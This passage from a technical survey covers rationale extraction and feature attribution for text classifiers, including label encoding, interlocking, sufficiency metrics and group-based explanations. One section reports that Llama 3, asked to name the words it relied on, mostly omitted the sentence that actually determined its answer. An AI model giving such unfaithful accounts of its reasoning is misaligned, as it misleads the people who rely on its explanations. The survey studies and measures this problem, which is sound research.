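where L_p is the predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's loss and h is a margin fixed in advance. The term is zero once the complement predictor does worse than the predictor by at least h.

Suppose h is 0.5 and the selector keeps "taste" and "flat". If the predictor gives the negative class a probability of 0.85, its cross-entropy loss is 0.16. If the complement predictor gives it 0.30, its loss is 1.20, so the extra term is zero. Now suppose the selector keeps only the full stop. The predictor might reach 0.98 by using the code, but the complement predictor has almost the whole review and might reach 0.90. The losses are then 0.02 and 0.11, so the selector incurs an extra term of 0.41 for using the code.

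The 2019 experiments also included a selector that first classifies the full text and then receives that class as an input, which makes a code easier to learn. The table gives accuracies on reviews of appearance, with rationales of about eight words. A classifier given the full text reached 87.1 per cent.

| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 74.3 | 83.1 |
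| Lei and colleagues | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Lei and colleagues, with complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Selector that receives the class | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Selector that receives the class, with complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The fourth row is strong evidence of encoding. The predictor did as well with eight words as with the full text, yet removing those words hurt performance less than removing words at random. The words contained little evidence, so the choice of words must have supplied most of the information. On reviews that cover several aspects, 68.4 per cent of this selector's words were in sentences about appearance, and the complement predictor raised that share to 85.7 per cent.

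Two people also tried to guess the class from the words left after each method had removed its rationale. They were right 63.5 per cent of the time with the old method and 58.0 per cent with the full new method, where chance is 50 per cent.

In the best case, a classifier using only the remaining words was still about 73 per cent accurate. Many reviews repeat their evidence, so selecting eight words can't remove all of it. Pushing the model to leave no useful words behind can also make it select words that correlate with the class only spuriously. In a task about the relation between two nouns, the full model also selected "loans", from a clause about paying off college loans, when the nouns were "software" and "company". The researchers suspect a bias in the dataset.

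### Checking the selection with random masks

Jethani and colleagues trace encoding to joint training, in which the predictor adapts to the selector's masks and can learn to infer the class from the masks themselves. Their test, EVAL-X, uses a separate predictor trained only on random masks, which keep each feature with probability 0.5 regardless of the input. These masks carry no information about the class, so the predictor can learn to predict it only from the visible values. Almost every beer review contains a full stop, so when the predictor sees only a full stop, the probability it gives to a negative review should be roughly the overall share of negative reviews.

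Retraining an ordinary predictor on the selected inputs would not be an adequate test, because the new predictor could learn the same code. FRESH, which trains its final classifier on text selected beforehand, has the same limitation. It gives the first classifier no incentive to develop a code, but if the selection contained one, the final classifier could use it.

Jethani and colleagues also turned the test into a training method, REAL-X. Its predictor trains on randomly masked inputs, and its selector must find features that let the predictor identify the class. The results below are for handwritten digits. INVASE is another system with joint training.

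| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

With ten digits, 11.4 per cent is close to guessing. Two radiologists also ranked selections from 50 chest X-rays by whether they were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the three jointly trained systems averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

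In a 145-word text, a random mask keeps about 72 words and almost never as few as 14. EVAL-X is therefore extrapolating far beyond its training examples when it scores a rationale of a tenth of the text. Jethani and colleagues prove that EVAL-X is correct at its optimum but acknowledge that training may not reach it.

Another problem is that a selector can omit a feature that determines which other features matter. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, means that heart imaging is informative about the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the right image and then leave that value out of the rationale. Jethani and colleagues call troponin a *control flow* feature and prove that the joint objective favours omitting such features. On three synthetic datasets, REAL-X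 selected the control flow feature every time, while the jointly trained systems selected it in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. However, REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE.

### A formal definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, compare two probabilities. One is the probability of the class given that certain tokens have certain values. The other is the probability of the class given those values and the fact that the selector chose exactly those tokens. An explanation is *encoding* if, for some set of selections that occurs with positive probability,

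P(class | values) ≠ P(class | values, and the selector chose these tokens)

If all beer reviews end in a full stop and half of them are negative, the probability that a review is negative given its final full stop is 0.5. If the selector keeps the full stop only in negative reviews, the probability given that the full stop was kept is 1. The difference between the two probabilities comes from the mask, which records the words the selector kept. When the probabilities are equal, the mask adds no information about the class beyond what the visible words contain.

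The definition also covers selections that seem harmless. Suppose a selector keeps "flat" in "the taste is flat" but keeps other words when a review denies that the taste is flat. Choosing "flat" then signals that no negation precedes it, which a reader can't tell from the word alone. Selecting the whole phrase "the taste is flat" would show the reader that there is no negation.

Puli and colleagues use a small calculation to compare evaluations. Let a, b and c be fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0, so c is the control flow feature. A selector that shows a when c is 1, and b otherwise, is encoding. Someone who sees only the value of a can predict the label with probability 0.7. Learning that the selector chose a raises that probability to 0.9.

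A test that predicts from the remaining features does not detect this. Once the relevant coin is hidden, the other two give no information about the label, so the selection gets a perfect score. Puli and colleagues prove this for ROAR, a test that masks the selected inputs and retrains a predictor on the rest. The complement predictor also predicts from the remaining features, so it cannot detect an omitted control flow feature of this kind.

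EVAL-X does better. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability that the visible values give to the true label, and Puli and colleagues prove that no encoding explanation can reach its best possible score. But a limit on length may put that score out of reach, and then an encoding explanation can rank above an honest one. Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (information about the label in the choice, given the values)

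They set α to 20. The scores for the coin example follow directly from the formulas, and higher is better.

| Selected features | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, with whichever of a and b counts | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only whichever of a and b counts | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always c alone | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

If the selector can show only one feature, EVAL-X scores the encoding selection higher than the uninformative, non-encoding one, and STRIPE-X reverses the order. Puli and colleagues prove that, for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough α ranks the non-encoding one higher. But the α required depends on how strongly the explanation encodes, so with any fixed α, some slightly encoding explanations will still rank too high. A large α also magnifies errors in the estimated penalty.

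The tests also detected encoding in REAL-X. When Puli and colleagues restricted it to one feature in a simulation like the coin example, it left out the control flow feature on at least 80 per cent of inputs. On an image task where it had to choose one of four patches, it did so on every image. Training the predictor on random masks therefore doesn't prevent encoding when the length limit is too low to fit the real evidence.

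The researchers found the same behaviour in Llama 3, a large language model from 2024, on artificial reviews. Each review gave one adjective for the writer's day and another for the movie, followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The researchers prompted the model to classify the sentiment and select every word it had relied on. In more than 70 per cent of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the movie but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The researchers count an explanation as encoding if its STRIPE-X score is below −0.69, and Llama 3 scored −2.78.

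A selector can also leak the label by leaving out opposing evidence. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation computed from the true class can predict that class better than the full input, because it gives low scores to features that make the class less likely. An explanation computed from the model's predicted class can still make the prediction look more certain than it is on some inputs. Reporting "taste" and "flat" without "not bad" is a mild example of this.

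### Interlocking

Even without a code, training may fail to find the best evidence. Suppose that early in training the selector keeps "The smell is not bad" and the predictor learns from phrases like it. If the selector then tries "the taste is flat", the predictor performs badly because it has not been trained on such phrases. The selector goes back to selecting phrases about the smell, and the predictor becomes even more specialised in them. Yu and colleagues call this *interlocking*.

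They illustrate it with two sentences, of which one is more informative. The numbers are losses, so lower is better.

| | Predictor fitted to the informative sentence | Predictor fitted to the other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps the informative sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps the other sentence | 20 | 2 |

The best pair of selector and predictor has a loss of 1. A pair with a loss of 2 is still stuck, because changing only the selector raises the loss to 10 and changing only the predictor raises it to 20.

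Changing the selector gradually doesn't help. If the selector keeps the informative sentence with probability π, the average loss for a fixed predictor changes linearly with π. If the predictor adapts to every value of π, the loss is the lower of the two predictors' lines. It rises from 2 at π = 0 to 7.3 at π = 2/3, then falls to 1 at π = 1. Yu and colleagues prove that the loss after the predictor has adapted is always concave in the selector's probabilities, so it can have many local minima like the one at π = 0.

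Their fix, A2R (attention-to-rationale), adds a second predictor during training. This predictor receives the whole text with a soft weight on each part, so it keeps learning from parts that the hard mask would hide. The selector learns through this second predictor, and an extra loss term keeps the two predictors' outputs close. After training, only the predictor with the hard mask remains.

To provoke interlocking, Yu and colleagues first trained the predictor on only the opening sentences of beer reviews, for up to 20 passes through the data. Opening sentences usually discuss appearance, while the task was to predict the rating for smell or palate. In a second experiment, they put a comma or a full stop before each review, using one mark for 80 per cent of the positive reviews and the other for 80 per cent of the negative ones. The table compares a standard selector and predictor with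 A2R. F1 measures how closely the selected text overlaps with human markings.

| Aspect and setting | Standard: accuracy | Standard: F1 | Standard: chose first sentence | A2R: F1 | A2R: chose first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palate, 10 passes | 77.3 | 5.5 | 63.9% | 45.5 | 27.5% |
| Smell, 20 passes | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.5% | 46.3 | 41.5% |
| Palate, 20 passes | 75.6 | 0.6 | 100.0% | 0.6 | 97.0% |
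| Smell, added punctuation | 83.3 | 3.4 | 99.9% | 53.2 | 29.8% |
| Palate, added punctuation | 82.0 | 0.6 | 100.0% | 43.5 | 29.6% |

The standard system's accuracy stayed between 75 and 84 per cent even when it almost never chose the right sentence, so checking accuracy alone would miss the failure. A2R overcame this problem in most settings but failed after 20 passes on palate. A version with only soft weights failed there too, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small. On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, with almost no change for appearance. These results come from small recurrent networks, and the soft predictor's theoretical advantage depends on assumptions about its loss.

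### Spurious evidence, found or created

The researchers put the correlation between the added punctuation and the label into the data in that experiment, so the punctuation is not label encoding. A rationale that includes the comma correctly shows what the predictor used. Such an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still reveal a bad classifier that relies on a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a reason for it. Minimizing prediction error does not train the selector to avoid these patterns.

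*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) divides the data into *environments*, such as reviews from different sources, and requires that the same predictor be optimal in all of them. Suppose a comma goes with positive reviews 90 per cent of the time in one environment and 60 per cent in another. The best predictor from commas then differs between the two, so a rationale made of commas violates the requirement. The word "flat" meets the requirement if it indicates a negative review equally often in both. The method therefore can't identify a shortcut that is equally predictive in every environment. The requirement enters training as a penalty, which has to be balanced against prediction accuracy. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) criticises a later alternative that has no such penalty, because shortcuts can still compete with real causes for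 selection. It argues that training should instead favour a shortcut no more than it favours noise.

Yue and colleagues look for the shortcuts directly. For example, a negative film review may mention a "lukewarm response" on review sites, which predicts the label but is not a reason for the reviewer's own opinion. They first train an ordinary selector and predictor, then run both on a smaller set of texts with human markings. Any run of three or more tokens that the model selected but the annotators did not mark counts as a shortcut. One version of their method then trains the predictor to give every class the same probability when it receives only the shortcut. On five collections from the ERASER benchmark, they report that their method predicts labels better and agrees more with human markings than unsupervised and semi-supervised methods do.

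With this repair, training is no longer fully unsupervised. The repair also treats disagreement with annotators as proof of a bad reason. If the model selected "is not bad" in the beer review and an annotator marked only the criticism of the taste, the repair would classify genuine counter-evidence as a shortcut.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that clean data would not solve the problem, because the selector can create a correlation that the data do not contain. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, with the word "but" in half of each, so that "but" is no evidence either way. Early in training, the selector might happen to keep "but" in 300 of the negative reviews and only 100 of the positive ones. Of the rationales containing "but" that the predictor receives, 75 per cent then come from negative reviews.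 The predictor learns to treat "but" as a sign of a negative review, and training then pushes the selector to keep "but" in still more negative reviews.

This is encoding by Puli and colleagues' definition, since the word alone gives a probability of 0.5 and the fact that it was selected gives 0.75. The example also shows how a code can develop gradually from sampling bias and persist because of interlocking. Liu and colleagues use attacks to expose these correlations, then add an instruction to training that keeps the predictor from learning them. They report gains over recent methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets, and results that match or beat those of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024. The mask could still carry information about the class even if accuracy or agreement with people improved, so a test such as STRIPE-X would still be useful.

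### What sufficiency and comprehensiveness can show

Sufficiency depends on which model supplies the probabilities. Suppose an ordinary classifier gives the full beer review a 0.90 probability of being negative. If the jointly trained predictor has learned to read a full stop as a code for "negative" and gives 0.98 from the full stop alone, sufficiency is −0.08, an excellent score. If the ordinary classifier, which has not learned the code, gives 0.50 from the same full stop, sufficiency is 0.40, a poor score.

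Testing explanations with an independent classifier isn't conclusive either, because developers can train for the score. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) invoke Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. According to Puli and colleagues, they suggest that even evaluations such as EVAL-X can give high scores to encoding explanations that optimise them directly.

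The two older measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, have a simpler weakness. A developer could train a classifier to give its answer a probability of 1 on any short fragment and to reverse its answer on any long text with gaps. For the beer review, the probability of the negative class might then be 0.90 for the full text, 1 for the rationale and 0 for the remainder. Sufficiency would be −0.10 and comprehensiveness 0.90, both nearly perfect, yet the highlighted words and the predictions on ordinary reviews could be the same as before. A milder form of the problem arises whenever a training loss contains something close to the evaluation measure, as in the self-training method of Brinner and Zarrieß.

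*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared the sufficiency of human-marked rationales with how well a model could learn to identify the marked tokens, and with how much its classification improved when training directed its attention to them. The comparison covered every combination of six datasets, with tasks from film sentiment to hate speech, and four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters.

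Sufficiency appeared unrelated to how easily models identified the marked tokens, and good sufficiency scores did not predict better classification. If sufficiency measured how informative a rationale is, rationales with good scores should have helped with both. Attention to rationales sometimes helped models classify texts from a new domain, but the benefit varied with the task and the model.

Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score mainly reflects the effect of the words outside the rationale. In one film review, the marked words "the greatest family-oriented" gave a higher probability of positive sentiment than the full sentence, because the rest of the sentence lowered it. On the same data, BERT's average scores were positive overall, which suggests that it relied on context, while those of ModernBERT, a more recent network of the same type, were negative. The researchers suggest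 that missing connecting words may simply affect the two models differently. They therefore regard sufficiency as a relative measure, suitable for ranking explanations of one model but hard to interpret as an absolute value. They tested ordinary classifiers on rationales marked by people, so their results don't show how often a trained selector gets a good score by encoding the label.

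## Why scores for single words fall short, and what groups can repair

An explanation can be free of encoding and still mislead if it gives every word a separate score. A reader of the beer review might ask what would happen to the mild praise without "not", without "bad", or without both, and no pair of scores is correct for all three cases. You et al. build a theory on this difficulty and use it to justify the learned groups in Sum-of-Parts.

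### Self-attributing networks

A *self-attributing network* is a model whose output is a weighted sum, with each term computed from a stated subset of the features:

f(x) = Σᵢ θ(x)ᵢ · h(x_Gᵢ), for i from 1 to m

Here Gᵢ is a set of features, and x_Gᵢ is the input with only those features kept. The network h turns x_Gᵢ into a number, and θ(x)ᵢ is that number's weight in the sum. The *contribution* of group i is the product αᵢ = θ(x)ᵢ · h(x_Gᵢ).

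Suppose h outputs positive numbers for praise and negative ones for criticism, and gives +1 to the group "not bad" and −3 to the group "taste", "flat". If the groups' weights are 0.25 and 0.75, their contributions are 0.25 and −2.25. The model adds these contributions to get its prediction, −2, and the same contributions make up the explanation.

This form comes from *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), which starts from linear regression and lets the coefficients depend on the input. Models of this kind differ mainly in their sets Gᵢ. Neural additive models use one feature per set, the image classifier BagNet uses fixed patches, and FRESH uses a single selection. You et al. call a model *per-feature* if every set contains exactly one feature.

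### Insertion and deletion error

The contribution assigned to a set of features should match the effect of adding or removing them. To measure the mismatch, You et al. compare the contributions with a target function f*, the true relation between inputs and labels. Let S be any set of features, x_S the input with only S kept, and x_¬S the input with S removed, where removing a feature means setting it to zero.

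insertion error = | f*(x_S) − f*(0) − sum of αᵢ over the groups that lie wholly inside S |

deletion error = | f*(x) − f*(x_¬S) − sum of αᵢ over the groups that share a feature with S |

A group thus counts as inserted only when it is complete, and as deleted as soon as it loses one feature. The total error sums the errors over all 2^d subsets of the d features. These errors are theoretical and differ from the insertion and deletion scores that researchers compute in experiments. In text, nobody observes f* on most subsets, because people label whole reviews, not fragments such as "smell but is".

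For single features, zero deletion error is the same as an older requirement called *Sensitivity-n*. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as holding when the scores of any n features add up to the change in output when those n are removed. None of the methods the paper compares satisfies it for every n.

"Not bad" is the smallest case in which the requirement is impossible to meet. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if "not" and "bad", respectively, are present and 0 otherwise. Treat the praise as the product x₁·x₂, which is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. Let a₁ and a₂ be the single-word scores.

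| Deleted | True drop | Drop according to single-word scores | Drop according to the group {not, bad} |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 1 | a₁ | 1 |
| "bad" | 1 | a₂ | 1 |
| both | 1 | a₁ + a₂ | 1 |

The total deletion error of the single-word scores is

|1 − a₁| + |1 − a₂| + |1 − a₁ − a₂|

The first two terms add up to at least |2 − a₁ − a₂|. The expressions 2 − a₁ − a₂ and 1 − a₁ − a₂ differ by exactly 1, so their absolute values add up to at least 1. Scores of 1 and 1 reach this minimum with an error of 1 on the pair, and scores of 0.5 and 0.5 reach it with an error of 0.5 on each word alone. The single group with a contribution of 1 has no error.

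### Lower bounds for longer products

You and colleagues state a lower bound on deletion error when f* is a product of d features, and another on insertion error when f* is a sum of two overlapping products. In both cases they write the search for the best scores as a linear program, a minimization with a linear objective and linear constraints. By their theorems, any feasible solution of the dual program, a companion problem used to find bounds, gives a lower bound on the total error. This is true of any linear program, and one feasible solution gives a bound of zero, so the theorems alone don't show that the error is large.

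The evidence for large errors comes from running a solver for up to 20 features and fitting a curve to the results, so the paper presents exponential growth as a conjecture. However, You and colleagues call it a theorem on their conference poster.

The exact minimum for deletion follows from a short calculation that is not in the paper. Let d be even, and let C(d, k) be the number of ways to choose k of the d features.

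1. The total error is a convex function of the scores, and swapping scores between features doesn't change it. Replacing all the scores with their average therefore can't increase the total, so some best solution gives every feature the same score a.
2. Deleting k features then produces an error of |1 − ka|. The total is the sum of C(d, k) · |1 − ka| for k from 1 to d.
3. Take a = 2/d, or any slightly smaller value down to 2/(d + 2). For sets of up to d/2 features, the predicted drop is at most 1, and for larger sets it is at least 1. Raising a within this range lowers the errors on the smaller sets and raises those on the larger ones. Since k · C(d, k) = d · C(d − 1, k − 1), both changes happen at the rate d · 2^(d−2), so they cancel. A convex function that is flat over a range has its minimum there.
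4. The terms containing a cancel as well. What remains is the number of non-empty sets with at most d/2 features, minus the number of larger sets.

The result is

minimum total deletion error = C(d, d/2) − 1

| Multiplied features | Subsets | Minimum total error | Mean error per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 251 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,755 | 0.18 |

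The conjecture is therefore right that the minimum total error grows exponentially. For large d, adding two features nearly quadruples it. But adding two features also exactly quadruples the number of subsets, so the mean error eventually shrinks. Much of the growth in the total comes from adding up more subsets, so it doesn't mean that the model keeps getting worse.

The mean error can also mislead, because it mostly reflects subsets of about ten features, which make up most of the subsets of 20. With the best common score of 0.1, the predicted drop is correct when ten features are deleted. When only one is deleted, the predicted drop is 0.1 but the true drop is 1, an error of 0.9. Readers are more likely to ask about one word than about ten, so the mean understates the error they would encounter.

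For insertion, by contrast, You and colleagues prove that setting all scores to zero gives a total error of at most 1 on a single product, because the product is zero for every incomplete set of features. They therefore divide the features into three equal parts, A, B and C, and let f* be the sum of two products, one of all features in A and B and the other of all features in B and C.

Even here, all-zero scores have a low mean error. There are 2^(d/3) subsets that contain all of A and B, and as many that contain all of B and C. Each complete product adds 1 to the error, so the total is 2^(1+d/3). With 18 features, the total error is 128 across 262,144 subsets, a mean of about 0.0005.

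Once each part has at least two features, no other single-feature scores can lower this total. We can show this by comparing four sets that differ only in which of two chosen features from B they contain. For any single-feature scores, the sum for the set with both, minus the sums for the two sets with one, plus the sum for the set with neither, is zero. The same combination of true values equals the number of complete products in the set with both, so the four errors add up to at least that number. Adding these bounds over all the relevant sets gives 2^(1+d/3) again.

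By this measure, the best single-word explanation of the two products is that no word matters. That explanation is wrong by 2 on the full text, the one input it is supposed to explain. The fitted curve is only a rough guide, because it gives about 139 for 18 features when the true minimum is 128.

### What groups can represent

If f* is a polynomial with m terms, m groups are enough for zero insertion and deletion error. (The paper counts terms that use the same set of features as one.) The proof groups the features in each term and sets the group's contribution to the term's value. A term appears only when all its features are present, and it disappears when any of them is removed. The error definitions count groups the same way, so the groups' total contribution always matches the change in f*.

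The theorem also covers a more realistic version of "not bad", in which "bad" alone is a criticism. Suppose "bad" is worth −2 alone, "not" is worth nothing alone, and the phrase is worth +1. Then

f* = −2·x₂ + 3·x₁·x₂

The groups {bad} and {not, bad}, with contributions of −2 and +3, have zero error. Deleting "not" removes the +3 and leaves −2, which is correct. The +3 combines the value of "not bad" on its own, +1, with the +2 needed to cancel the contribution of "bad". If h were an ordinary classifier that outputs +1 for "not bad", this group would need a weight of 3, but Sum-of-Parts restricts weights to between 0 and 1. The theorem shows that suitable functions θ and h exist, but not that a particular architecture can express them or that training will find them.

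The number of groups can also be very large. Any function of which tokens are kept can be written as a polynomial, but it may need a term for every non-empty subset of tokens. A 12-token review could therefore need 4,095 groups, whereas You and colleagues use at most 20 in their experiments. The theorem is useful only if a few interactions account for most of the prediction.

Zero error also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. For the product of all d features, the paper's proof uses one group containing all of them. Its deletion error is zero, but the reader learns only that the whole text produced the prediction. Neither error measure penalizes large groups.

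Irrelevant words do increase the error, however. Suppose f* for the beer review depends only on the product of "not" and "bad", and compare three explanations over all 4,096 subsets of the 12 tokens:

| Explanation | Total deletion error |
|---|---|
| Best single-word scores | 1,024 |
| One group of all 12 tokens | 1,023 |
| One group, {not, bad} | 0 |

The single-word scores incur their minimum error of 1 for each of the 1,024 combinations of the other ten tokens. The group of all 12 tokens is wrong whenever someone deletes only irrelevant tokens, because it predicts a drop that doesn't occur. The small group therefore has the lower deletion error here, and the whole text is an acceptable group by this measure only when every word interacts with every other. In practice, group size has to be limited to keep the groups readable.

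### Explanation error is not prediction error

You and colleagues present the bounds as limits on performance and say that per-feature networks cannot model even simple polynomials. In the abstract of the published version, they write that group-based networks can achieve "zero error and thus high performance". This doesn't follow from their definitions, because the weight θ(x)ᵢ may depend on the whole input.

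A per-feature network can use this freedom to predict anything. If h outputs 1 for the word "bad", the weight of "bad" is f*(x), and all other weights are zero, then the prediction is exactly f*(x), however complicated f* may be. For the product x₁·x₂, the network is correct even when "bad" is absent, because the correct output is then zero. Yet on the phrase "not bad" it gives all the credit to "bad" and none to "not", for a total deletion error of 1. The bound limits how well the scores can describe the effects of deletions, but not how accurate the prediction can be.

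*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) acknowledges this freedom, noting that a model with unrestricted weights is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no more interpretable. The paper therefore requires similar weights for similar inputs, so that the model behaves like a linear one near each input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) similarly warns that, without explicit constraints, a network's internal values may depend on interactions between features and produce unstable explanations.

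The claim about performance is correct for models with fixed weights, such as neural additive models, where each term depends on only one feature. Such a model's output for a fragment is its output for the empty input plus the contributions of the features in the fragment. If its output for the empty input is correct, its insertion error on a fragment equals its prediction error on that fragment. It can't learn the product x₁·x₂, because if its outputs for "not" alone, "bad" alone and the empty text are correct, its output for "not bad" must be zero.

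For networks with flexible weights, the theory supports groups as a better form of explanation. Experiments must determine whether groups also make predictions more accurate.

### Other impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, had already proved, for a different reason, that single-feature scores can fail. Their result concerns methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular post-hoc methods. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

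Two models, each with one feature, illustrate the problem. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The first model outputs the feature's value. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.2 at a feature value of 0.8, then falls to 1 at the input and keeps falling. Both outputs change from 0 to 1, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But increasing the feature slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

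Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for reasonably flexible classes of models, no test based only on such scores can reliably tell two kinds of local behaviour apart. In the worst case, the test's rates of correct answers for the two kinds add up to at most 1, the same as random guessing. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests of whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the model was sensitive to that feature. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

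According to You and colleagues, this earlier result shows only that linear explanations fail on complex models with many linear pieces, which they find unsurprising. They call their own assumption the "polar opposite" because their bounds concern very simple functions. They add that the earlier paper doesn't clearly suggest what to do instead.

Neither criticism is fair. The theorem requires a class that includes functions with just two linear pieces outside the region of interest. Its counterexamples are sums of single-feature functions, where single-feature contributions can have zero insertion and deletion error, so groups would not repair the failure. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that for models of the form ax^n − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time under mild conditions.

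They also recommend querying the model repeatedly on altered inputs as an alternative. In one example, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether a model relies on a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent. The guarantee assumes a known limit on how fast the model's output can change.

The newer bounds have two advantages for text. They apply to any single-feature scores, however computed, while the earlier theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear. The earlier theorem also assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but a token that is either kept or removed has only two.

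The dispute leaves out another kind of complexity, the range of functions that the model could be. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows this range. They show that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and that gradients are uninformative if it could be any differentiable function. Identifying a model gets harder as a reader has to consider more functions, so even a very simple model can be hard to identify from its scores.

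The word "correlated" is a last source of confusion. You and colleagues use it for features that are multiplied together, but in statistics it means that features tend to vary together in the data. The bound for "not bad" depends only on how the two words combine, so it holds even if they occur independently of each other. Features that are correlated in the statistical sense carry overlapping information, and equally good models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of the features can then be faithful, stable and complete. "Flat" and "stale" in the same review could raise this problem without interacting as "not" and "bad" do.

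## Groups of features that interact or repeat one another

Two words can belong in the same group because they interact or because they repeat each other. In a beer review, "not" and "bad" interact because they express praise only in combination, while "flat" and "dull" repeat the same complaint. Designers of a method for learning groups have to choose which kind it should find, because an objective that suits one kind usually puts the words of the other kind into separate groups.

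### What the second word adds

*Mutual information*, written I(X; Y), measures how much we learn about Y, on average, from knowing X. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds gives us one bit of information. *Conditional* mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), measures how much more we learn about Y from X, on average, when we already know Z.

In one invented collection of reviews, every review calls the beer either "good" or "bad", with equal probability, and a random half put "not" in front of that word. "Good" and "not bad" are positive, and "bad" and "not good" are negative. In a second invented collection, half the reviews contain both "flat" and "dull" and are negative, and the other half contain neither word and are positive.

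| Information about the class | "not", "bad" | "flat", "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Either word alone | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| What the second word adds to the first | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Both words together | 1 bit | 1 bit |

*A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral, 2021) divides the information that two features carry about the class into three kinds. *Synergistic* information is available only from both features together, *redundant* information is available from either one, and *unique* information is available from only one of them. A feature's mutual information with the class is the sum of its unique and redundant information. Its conditional mutual information with the class, given the other feature, is the sum of its unique information and the synergistic information.

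Most real pairs of features are partly synergistic and partly redundant. In ordinary reviews, for example, "bad" is some evidence of a negative opinion even if we don't know whether "not" precedes it. If the synergistic and redundant parts are equal, the two measurements agree and the features appear unrelated. We can't calculate the parts from mutual information alone, because there are four unknown parts and only three independent measurements. Researchers have proposed several extra definitions to supply the missing constraint, and these differ in subtle ways.

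The table shows why the two kinds need different objectives. An objective that rewards prediction and penalizes every token will keep both "not" and "bad", but only one of "flat" and "dull". If words are added one at a time, however, the search may never find "not" and "bad", because the first one added doesn't improve the prediction. An objective that rewards grouping words that predict one another will put "flat" with "dull". It doesn't reward grouping "not" with "bad", because in the first collection neither word makes the other more likely.

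### L2X and the single most informative set

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses the first sort of objective. Its method, L2X, explains a trained classifier by selecting the k features that together have the highest mutual information with the classifier's output. This mutual information can't be computed directly for a neural network, so a second network learns to predict the classifier's output from the selected features. The average log-probability it assigns to that output is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the mutual information, and training raises this bound. To select features, L2X makes k Gumbel-softmax draws over all the features and takes each feature's largest value across the draws. Two draws can land on the same feature, so a selection may contain fewer than k features.

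Because L2X evaluates the set as a whole, it can find features that are informative only together. In one artificial dataset, the class depended on the product of two features out of ten, and neither was informative alone. L2X ranked the right pair highly, as did the attribution methods SHAP and DeepLIFT.

On IMDB film reviews, which average 231 words, L2X selected ten words from each. When Chen and colleagues blanked out the other words, the original classifier gave the same answer on over 90 per cent of reviews. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for people who read the full review. High agreement is not necessarily a good sign, because a selector that reads the whole review may achieve it by leaving out opposing evidence.

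L2X also returns one undivided set. With k at 4, it might highlight "not", "bad", "taste" and "flat" in the beer review, but the output wouldn't show that these are two pairs. A second complaint such as "dull" could replace "flat" in the set.

### Grouping features that carry the same information

For some purposes, people want to see the repeated features. A biologist who learns that one gene predicts a disease will also want to know which other genes carry the same signal. *Instance-wise Feature Grouping* (Masoomi, Wu and colleagues, 2020) contrasts its method with mRMR, an older technique that keeps only one of two interchangeable features. The newer method keeps both in one group, and the groups can differ from one input to the next.

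They define two kinds of redundancy. Let Xⱼ be one feature, X all the features, Y the class and Z a set of variables already known.

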